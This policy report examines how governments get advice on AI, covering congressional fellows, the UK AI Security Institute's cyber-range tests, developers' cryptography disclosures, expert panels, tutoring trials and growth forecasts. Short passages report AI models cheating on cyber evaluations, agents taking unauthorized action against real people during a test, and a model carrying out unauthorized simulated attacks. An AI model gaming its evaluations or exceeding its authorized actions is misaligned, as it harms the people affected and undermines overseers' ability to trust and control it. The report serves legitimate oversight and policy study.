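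*What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) describes how she analysed proposed AI laws, met companies and constituents, and trained Kelly's staff to use AI. She also handled bills on space and aviation, so even a fellow recruited for AI did not work on it full-time.

Wagstaff drew up a list of ideas for AI legislation, and Kelly told her which ones he preferred. One was to teach the public what AI can and can't do. Lawyers had already submitted court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented, and Wagstaff thought other people would make similar mistakes with their money or health. She modeled the idea on the government's financial literacy campaigns. She had written many research papers but never a bill, so she relied on a guidebook and Kelly's permanent staff.

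The resulting Consumers LEARN AI Act required the Commerce Department to write a national strategy and run a public campaign in several languages. The campaign would explain where people encounter AI, how to protect their data and how to avoid deception. It would also give advice on particular uses, such as personal finance and health care.

Wagstaff then had to find a Republican to lead the bill with Kelly, preferably one on the Senate Commerce Committee, which would decide whether the bill advanced. Some offices were busy with a different AI topic. One objected that Kelly wasn't on the committee, and another asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Mike Rounds of South Dakota eventually agreed, and he and Kelly introduced the bill on 30 July 2024, eleven months after Wagstaff's flight to Washington.

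The bill did not pass before that Congress ended. In May 2025 Kelly and Rounds introduced a combined bill with Senators Todd Young and Brian Schatz, who had proposed their own one-year campaign. The combined bill kept the advice on particular uses and extended the campaign to five years, but dropped the national strategy and provided no money. In July 2025 it was still before the Commerce Committee.

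This is a good result for somebody who had never worked in Congress, though it is hard to say how much Wagstaff changed the law. Young and Schatz had come up with the idea of a literacy campaign independently, so the Senate would probably have had some bill on the subject without her. Finding a partner also had little to do with machine learning. Her technical knowledge mattered more in choosing the problem and deciding what the public needed to know, but those choices are harder to see in the final text.

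The idea outlasted the fellowship because Kelly and Rounds were still in the Senate and wanted to continue. If Kelly had lost interest, nobody else would have had the job of reviving it. There are also too few fellows. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, counts 36 congressional fellows from the association's programme for about 90 openings, which leaves roughly three in five unfilled.

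### Comparing the models

| Source of advice | Speed | Depth | Independence | Memory across elections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, until 1995 | 18 months or more for some reports | 100 to 300 pages on average | Board split evenly between parties | Permanent staff | $22 million a year |
| GAO's team | Months or longer for a full assessment | Detailed reports and audits | Non-partisan agency | Permanent staff, but no law protects the team | Part of GAO's budget |
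| Congressional Research Service | Fast | Broad coverage | Non-partisan agency | Permanent staff | Part of its general budget |
| Proposed new office | Two weeks for a question | Quick answers and long studies | Both parties would help govern it | Some staff would leave within a year | $6 million requested, about $100 million estimated |
| Fellow | Often the same day | One person's expertise | Works for one politician | Usually leaves after a year or two | Outside funders usually pay |

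Permanent staff can remember which predictions about AI failed, which is useful even though much of what an expert knows about AI goes out of date. An analyst who told a committee in March 2026 that AI systems could not play unfamiliar games would have had to explain in September why that was no longer true, and would probably be more careful with the next prediction. A fellow who left in August would never have had to correct the advice, and the committee might have gone on believing it.

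A legislature can lose its permanent advisory staff if their budget is cut. The law let OTA's director serve for up to six years, but Congress voted on the office's funding every year, and the even split between the parties on its board did not protect it when the new majority wanted cuts. Germany's office is harder to close because parliament would have to end a contract with an outside institute as well as cut a budget line, although a determined parliament could still do both.

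The 1972 act also forbids OTA to operate laboratories or test facilities, a limitation that matters more for AI than it did for most technologies OTA studied. Lawyers might disagree about whether a few analysts running an AI model on rented computers would be operating a test facility. If they were, a revived OTA would have to rely on companies, universities or the executive branch to find out what the model could do.

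## How do governments find out what new AI systems can do?

Some governments now employ people to test frontier models, so they no longer depend entirely on what developers tell them. Officials also receive confidential warnings from AI companies, and panels of scientists review the published evidence for governments. Tests provide the most up-to-date information but cover only a few narrow questions. Scientific reviews cover many more, but usually months after the evidence came in.

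### Government testing institutes

An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and reports to officials. Britain set one up in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for not leaving the work to companies: developers' own safety research had no common standard, and some tests need secret knowledge that only governments have. A company's staff can't fully judge whether a chatbot's answer would help a weapons programme if the relevant facts are classified.

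The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, nearly twice the last budget of the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, adjusted for inflation. By the end of 2025, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

The public version of a model has safeguards that make it refuse many dangerous requests, so testing it does not show what the model could do if somebody got round them. AISI therefore wants a version without safeguards, preferably before the model goes on sale. Only the developer can supply one, and British law does not require it to. AISI relies instead on voluntary arrangements, and has described collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

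The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which also depends on voluntary agreements. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Under that name, it tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with the British institute in late 2024. The two institutes continued to work together after the US administration changed. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it was less capable of cyberattacks than the leading American models.

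Testers don't need a company's permission to examine an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numbers that make it work. In July AISI reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A minister can use that gap as a rough guide to how long a dangerous ability will remain limited to a few companies' models.

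Independent tests can also correct the impression left by a product launch. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described a test in which the model never went beyond its authorized target. Later that month, AISI reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. A minister who knew only OpenAI's result would have thought the problem was solved, though both results may be right because the tests were different.

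Somebody also has to check how a model reached its score, because AISI found that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testing can also do harm, so a government that opens such an institute has to contain the systems it tests. During a routine AISI evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way, and tightened its security.

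Outsiders can't easily trace how the results reach ministers, because they can't see the private advice. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so its staff can brief ministers directly, and it publishes many of its findings. DSIT said in *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) that AISI's research continued to inform British policy.

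Legislators can't always find out which models AISI has tested. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a written question from January about whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had with Google's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing. So if AISI publishes nothing about a model, an MP can't tell whether AISI found nothing alarming, found something it wanted to keep quiet, or never received the model.

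### The test of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a closed environment for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts it with an easier range, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete in April. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

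| Model | Runs in which it took control | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

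Three conditions of the test affect what a minister can conclude from it:

| Condition | What a minister might wrongly believe without hearing it |
|---|---|
| AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off | Any paying customer could do this today |
| Nobody was defending the network | It would work just as well against a company whose security team is on watch |
| A setup error gave the models extra starting access | The models had to break through the network's outer layer first |

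A minister needs to hear all three. A note with room for only one should cover the safeguards, because the most alarming misreading is that the public already has this tool. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes that warning in its short summary.

The result still matters even though the safeguards were off. In February AISI had described an automated way to break the strongest defences on AI models. Open models may also catch up. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put a comparable open model between January and April 2027. That possibility is a reason to prepare, but AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

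The test network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was responding to intrusions. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, which might give a security team time to notice and stop it, but AISI did not test whether one would. The result is therefore better evidence about a firm where nobody watches the network at night than about a large organisation such as a major bank.

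The extra starting access is the easiest condition to leave out, but it affects how the minister can describe the result. AISI had meant the models to break into the outer machines before reaching protected parts of the network. The extra access let them skip that step, and nobody knows whether they would have managed it.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit*, lists further limits of the test. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, so the result may overstate what the model could do against a real one. The result may also understate the model's ability, since a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could have improved its performance. An adviser who passes on only the reassuring limits will mislead the minister as badly as one who passes on none.

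These problems affect the comparison between models less, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. An accurate note could be this short: "With safeguards off, two recent OpenAI models took over a well-secured test network that nobody was defending, starting from a better position than the testers intended. An older model failed every time." It should not add that OpenAI's models are the most dangerous, because AISI has not yet reported results on this network for other companies' models.

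AISI's finding also supported OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability, and that support is more useful to officials than the company's word alone. According to Constantin, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched the model the following week, and the public report came out about two weeks later. Ministers could have known the result before the launch, though nothing published shows that they did.

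Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the network's design, responded to the results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It makes sense for testers to report what a model did on the range and for the security agency to judge the risk, because the agency knows which companies and public services are badly protected.

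### Private warnings from developers

A developer may also tell officials about an ability before the public learns of it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on their unreleased models that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps payments and messages secure. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

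The companies had already told the US government about the discoveries, which it mentioned in a warning on 2 December. They had also consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. Early notice gave the government time to advise the operators of sensitive networks before attackers learned there was something to look for, and to brief its allies. The companies now plan to move to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

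Officials can check a mathematical weakness once they have the details, whoever found it. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the British agency, after a briefing from the Americans, confirmed the discovery as new and valid. It is much harder for officials to tell whether a company has reported everything its models found, and they rely on the company's own records for when each discovery happened. They also can't be sure that nobody else has found the same weaknesses. Two companies found them separately within months, which suggests that a third could, and the companies themselves point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

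AISI chose the task in the Zero Energy test and saw the failures as well as the successes. The companies disclosed their cryptography findings responsibly, but officials who depend on such notices know only about the problems that a company looked for, found and decided to report.

The public has even less to go on, because the companies are withholding their methods and exact discovery timelines. The government's announcements also differed in tone. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes two notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

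Both can be true, since a serious danger may still be some way off. But a foreign minister or a state governor who read only one would have a very different sense of urgency depending on which one it was. Journalists also had to interpret the wording. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to*, took the companies' statement as a strong hint that no disaster was imminent. A government that wants others to act on secret findings should at least agree on one description of how soon the danger might arrive.

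### The International AI Safety Report

Most governments have no large testing institute, and those that have one still need to know how a single result fits with the rest of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* tries to provide that context. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

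A team of more than 30 people, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and an expert panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers consider the comments but decide for themselves what to change.

Governments nominate reviewers for the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, but can't veto its wording. The climate scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have less freedom, because governments approve the summary of each report line by line. Bengio's team can therefore work faster and write more frankly, but a minister can also disown the finished report more easily. The 2026 edition lists China, India and Kenya among the governments with nominees on its review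 panel, but not the United States, although many American scientists took part.

The report also has some ties to government. AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute, provide its secretariat, and the UK government owns the copyright. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta comment on the draft. They know things about their models that nobody else does, so leaving them out would make the report less accurate, but readers have to trust the writers to reject self-serving suggestions.

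Bengio and colleagues say their report is meant to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma" of whether to act early or wait. AI systems improve faster than researchers can study their effects, so the report can't remove the dilemma. Instead, Bengio and colleagues separate documented harms from uncertain ones and mark the gaps in the evidence. Fraud using AI-generated content is documented, for example, although nobody has good figures on how common it is. A minister could reasonably act on fraud now while paying for research on a risk with weaker evidence.

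A yearly report is slow for this subject. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes how AISI measures the length of cyber tasks a model can reliably complete, based on how long a human expert would need. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. By May, newer models had exceeded that rate too. In the year or so between the report's two editions, task length would almost triple at the November rate and grow about sixfold at the February rate.

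Bengio's team has tried to keep the report current. It published two short updates between the full editions, in October and November 2025. For the 2026 edition, it narrowed the report to risks from the most capable systems, dropping subjects such as copyright and bias. It also added forecasts and scenarios, so that someone reading the report in December has some idea of what might have changed since February.

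These measures help, but an annual report is still better suited to subjects that change slowly, such as why tests may fail to predict behaviour in real use, or which kinds of safeguard exist. Governments should not rely on it for the latest cyber capabilities. An official could read the report once and then use AISI's results to update its figures.

### The panels of the United Nations and the European Union

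The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments, and no more than two may have the same nationality. The panel must produce a yearly report that summarises the evidence relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

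The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. American opposition matters because many leading AI developers are American, and the panel can't make any of them answer its questions. Bommasani (2025) had already doubted the panel's future in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, after President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025, and wrote that the panel's exact function remained unclear.

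The panel's strength is that it can reach countries that have no seat at a summit and no money for a testing institute. It can also study wider questions that Bengio's team does not cover, such as effects on human rights. The General Assembly timed the first annual report for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. The panel has had time for only one report, so it is too early to tell whether leaders use its work.

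The European Union's scientific panel has the narrower, more practical job of advising the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. EU rules allow the panel up to 60 experts, none of whom may have ties to AI developers that would compromise their judgement.

Members can also issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a particular model may pose a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer or test the model itself. An alert doesn't force the Commission to act, but it reaches officials who have legal powers, whereas the UN panel can only publish its findings.

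The EU panel is also new, and its record will be harder to judge. Alerts may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, so the public may not hear about the most important ones. If the Commission regularly explains what it did after each alert, even without the details, that would be a better sign of the panel's influence.

### How an expert report entered California law

California is a rare case in which outsiders can trace expert advice from a report to a statute. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier models, and asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to report on what the state should do instead. The group published a draft in March 2025, collected comments from experts and the public, and finished the report in June.

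In response to the evidence dilemma, Bommasani and colleagues noted that medical researchers can be expected to run randomised trials because their science is mature, whereas the science of testing AI is not. They therefore accepted other kinds of evidence, including simulations and the history of how governments had regulated the internet, consumer products and energy. They also recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that make companies reveal what they know. Such rules let a legislature learn more before it has to decide how dangerous the models are.

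Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. It follows much of the report:

| What the group favoured | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| More public information about safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model |
| A system for reporting harmful events | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days |
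| Protection for whistleblowers | Developers may not punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger |
| Testing by third parties | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| Thresholds that suit the law's purpose and can change | The law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, with extra duties for companies earning over $500 million a year |

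The report probably influenced SB 53's transparency rules more than its whistleblower protections. Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written the vetoed bill, included the whistleblower protections when he introduced SB 53 in early 2025. He added the main transparency rules in July, a few weeks after the final report. That timing suggests the group's work shaped those rules, or at least made them easier to pass.

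Not all of the ideas were new. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, so the law partly made existing company practices mandatory. The report was also politically useful regardless of its content, because a governor who had just vetoed a safety bill could cite it as proof that he took the subject seriously. In Carol Weiss's terms, the same report can help officials solve a problem and help a politician defend a decision.

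A less noticed rule requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. Test results published at a product launch would not cover such use. But the state has to rely on the company's summary, because the law did not create a laboratory where officials could check it.

### Should a conference speak for AI scientists?

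A leader who reads several expert reports may still not know what most AI researchers believe. Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report and a contributor to the international one, thinks this is a gap in the system. Thousands of papers produce evidence and Bengio's report gathers it together, but in his view no institution establishes scientific consensus, which he defines as general agreement among experts based on rigorous evidence that has built up over time.

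Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the best-known academic conference on AI, should run the process. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so a process run there could include far more researchers than a panel of 40. The conference's strong scientific reputation would also give politicians some reason to trust the result. Bommasani thinks the international AI summits are too political for the job. He compares the speeches American vice-presidents gave there. In 2023 Kamala Harris spoke about the full range of AI risks, while in 2025 J.D. Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

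One objection is that AI researchers disagree too much, so an official statement could hide their disputes behind vague wording or present a majority's guess as fact. Bommasani replies that the IPCC has ways to avoid this. IPCC authors seek agreement through discussion rather than voting, and when they can't agree, they can describe the competing interpretations and record dissent. They also use fixed terms for uncertainty, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. A minister who reads in an AI report that something "could" happen by 2030 can't tell whether the writers mean 5% or 60%.

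Bengio's report handles disagreement differently, by describing disputes among experts in the text. Its contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who is more sceptical of such predictions. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or of any individual contributor. Readers therefore learn that experts disagree, but not how many are on each side, which is often the first thing a minister asks.

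Bommasani acknowledges that AI companies employ many NeurIPS attendees, take part in the conference's leadership and supply much of its funding. He thinks the organisers can manage these conflicts of interest as they do in peer review. That may be too hopeful, because a statement on whether governments should regulate frontier models could affect the income of every company that sponsors the conference, whereas a biased review affects one paper.

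The IPCC's slow pace is a bigger problem. By Bommasani's count, it has produced six main reports in 37 years. Nobody could reach a careful consensus on what the latest AI model can do before the next one replaced it. The process would better suit questions that stay the same from one model to the next, such as which test conditions a developer should always disclose. Researchers who disagree about extinction risk could probably still agree on those conditions, and such an agreement would have made the Zero Energy result easier to explain.

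### What if a developer refuses access?

Every source of advice described here depends to some extent on AI companies. AISI needs them to hand over models without safeguards, the US government needs them to report what they find, and the scientific reports draw on research that company staff have written or reviewed. A company that dislikes a finding could refuse to cooperate next time.

The British arrangement has so far survived criticism. In September 2026 AISI published the finding about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorized attacks in simulations, and in November OpenAI still gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies have reasons to stay, since they get expert testing and a government finding can make their own safety claims more believable. But this example involves only one company, which was already rating its model as highly dangerous at the time. It does not show what a developer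 would do if AISI contradicted a claim that the developer's sales depended on.

eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan defended the voluntary system in August but did not rule out a law. There is a case for his caution. A company that cooperates willingly may send its own engineers to help and share an unfinished model, whereas one acting under a legal order may hand over exactly what the law demands and nothing else. The case for a law is that a voluntary system leaves out whoever chooses to stay away, and the most reckless developer has the most reason to do that.

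In the EU, the Commission has the legal power to require access to a general-purpose model and to fine a developer that refuses. Its evaluators may still need the developer's help to set the model up properly, since a poor setup can make a strong model look weak. They also have to know that the model exists. Both Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in cryptography with models they had not released, so a rule that applied only just before a public launch might have applied to those models too late.

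## What do social scientists add to the advice of technologists?

A minister can learn from a capability evaluation what a model can do under stated conditions. Social scientists study how people use the model, which depends on who adopts it, what they gain by using it well, what skills they have and what rules they work under.

The conditions in which a model is used can matter more than its abilities. A bank may have software that could do half of its clerks' work and still keep every clerk because it has not reorganised the office. The Zero Energy test could not show whether a security team would have stopped the attack. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human writing. But experimenters can make sure that people read the content, while a political campaign has to reach voters who may not be interested.

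Adoption also varies between countries. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, according to Bengio and colleagues, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The same model could therefore change one country's labour market and barely affect another's.

### AI tutors in Sierra Leone and Maryland

The clearest evidence comes from schools and universities, where researchers can assign AI tutors to classes by lottery. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The teacher set the goal, pupils worked through the material in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. Gemini mostly asked guiding questions and rarely gave the solution.

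Scores in these classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is very uncertain, as the data are consistent with any effect from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. Google estimates that a pupil one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45 standard deviations, while one equally far below average would gain only about 0.06.

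Liu, Sweet and colleagues found the opposite at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In autumn 2025, a lottery chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their course websites. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with the assistant, roughly the gap between the middle of the class and the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker evidence. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

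People used the two tutors very differently. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils completed the 12 hours Google asked for, because their teachers built lessons around Gemini. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access at Maryland ever opened the assistant. About 40% of those who opened it had only one session. Most instructors never switched the assistant from its default mode, which gives the answer directly, and only two ended the term with it in the mode that guides students towards an answer.

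Bartanen, an education professor, thinks such low use makes the fall in grades hard to believe. A rough calculation supports him. If the assistant affected only the 15% who opened it, it would have had to lower their grades by about 1.9 standard deviations to pull the average down by 0.29, enough to drop a typical student into the bottom 3% of the class. Perhaps the announcement encouraged students to use other chatbots, or the 15 instructors with the assistant happened to mark more harshly. A minister should not conclude from this trial that AI tutors lower grades. It is better evidence that students given a tutor may not use it to learn.

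*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy website. Nearly every pupil tried it, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Pupils' gains were similar to those from practising on the website without AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that, among 7,200 students, AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes improved learning.

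Giving AI to teachers can also backfire. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a trial in which pupils felt less motivated after their teachers got an AI assistant, and pupils of the weaker teachers scored lower in their final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that teachers relied too heavily on the assistant.

### Would a newer model have done better?

The Maryland assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already old in autumn 2025. The Sierra Leone classes used Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for the last three weeks, Gemini 3.0 Pro. Current models are much stronger, which may lead readers to ignore both trials.

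A stronger model might have given better explanations to the Maryland students who used the product, but it could not have taught the 85% who never opened it. A more attractive product might have persuaded more of them to try it. Google itself says that more accurate or more personalised AI will not automatically help pupils who start behind, and suspects that motivation and reading skills will be the main barriers.

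The Sierra Leone result doesn't set a limit on what newer models can do either. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI, because the Gemini classes were given devices, worked in pairs and followed a new lesson structure. A ministry that bought Gemini without making these other changes might see a gain much smaller than 0.26.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) then tested how much such models helped people working in a laboratory.

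Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other half had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the trial, biology experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) had expected 27% and 12%.

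The models may still have been useful, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62.

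AI helped novices much more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices in the laboratory trial also had to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether the cells were healthy. Both groups, with and without AI, named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped them.

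Some of the obstacles came from the models, which often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models may well have fixed some of these errors. They are less likely to have made up for the novices' clumsiness, although better pictures or live video guidance might help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and a minister who cited it in December 2026 as proof that AI can't help amateurs would be misusing it. The trial tested only novices, so it does not show what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

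### Will AI transform the economy quickly?

The largest dispute between technologists and social scientists is about economic growth. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) describes three scenarios from Anthropic, in which the economy grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year, with unemployment reaching 12% in the third. A finance minister would need a very different budget for each scenario.

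*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for very rapid change. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the economist Anton Korinek, who is also affiliated with Anthropic. They argue that AI systems are taking over the work of improving AI. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If AI could do all of this work, each better system would add to the workforce that builds the next one, and years of progress might take months.

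Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Economists compare the two forces with a number called *r*, which is roughly how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort doubles. With AI doing the work, progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at a steady rate if it is 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

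They say that the data behind *r* are limited. Long training runs, tasks that AI cannot do, or a shortage of computing power for experiments might slow everything down. The evidence on computing power is mixed, and there is hardly any on training runs.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI but still think double-digit growth is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They accept in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that it is possible in theory. In a standard growth model, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there are only so many workers to run them. If machines can do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears and growth can explode.

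They argue that, in practice, five things would have to go right. AI would have to automate the whole economy quickly, and people would have to keep spending heavily on whatever it automated. Firms would have to invest, and somebody would need the income to buy what they made. AI-assisted cyberattacks would have to not destroy much of the gain. Finally, automated research would have to speed up technology in general.

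The condition about spending is the least obvious. If AI services made up 20% of the economy and grew by 50% a year, they would add ten percentage points to economic growth. But if they became so cheap that people spent only 4% of their money on them, the same growth rate would add only two points. Most spending would then go to things AI had not automated, such as land or a nurse's attention.

Moll and Imas also suggest first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, and only then guessing a growth rate. A country that grows by 4.7% a year doubles its income in that time, which would already be remarkable for a rich economy. At 16.6%, it would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline.

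The evidence so far fits slow diffusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues found that firms were adopting AI quickly, but that most used it lightly or not at all and the effects on employment and productivity were small. Small national effects can still hide serious local ones. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports a warning that white-collar workers may face a "China shock", a reference to the import competition that eliminated much of the employment in some American manufacturing towns while the national economy kept growing.

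The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and mostly about how much of the economy can change as fast as software does. Chan and colleagues forecast the speed of AI research, not GDP, and they admit that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. And Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun.

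Leaders would be mistaken to treat slow economic growth as a sign of safety. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and deliver each dose of vaccine. Even if an economist's GDP forecast for 2030 is right, the government could face a biological or cyber emergency well before then.

### Whose forecasts have held up?

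In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and took part in a forecasting panel, compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened |
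|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
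| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | Its own timetable | Events moved 70–90% as fast |
| AI company leaders | Progress within six months | Usually within six to 18 months |
| Most forecasters | No large effect on GDP or employment yet | Correct so far |

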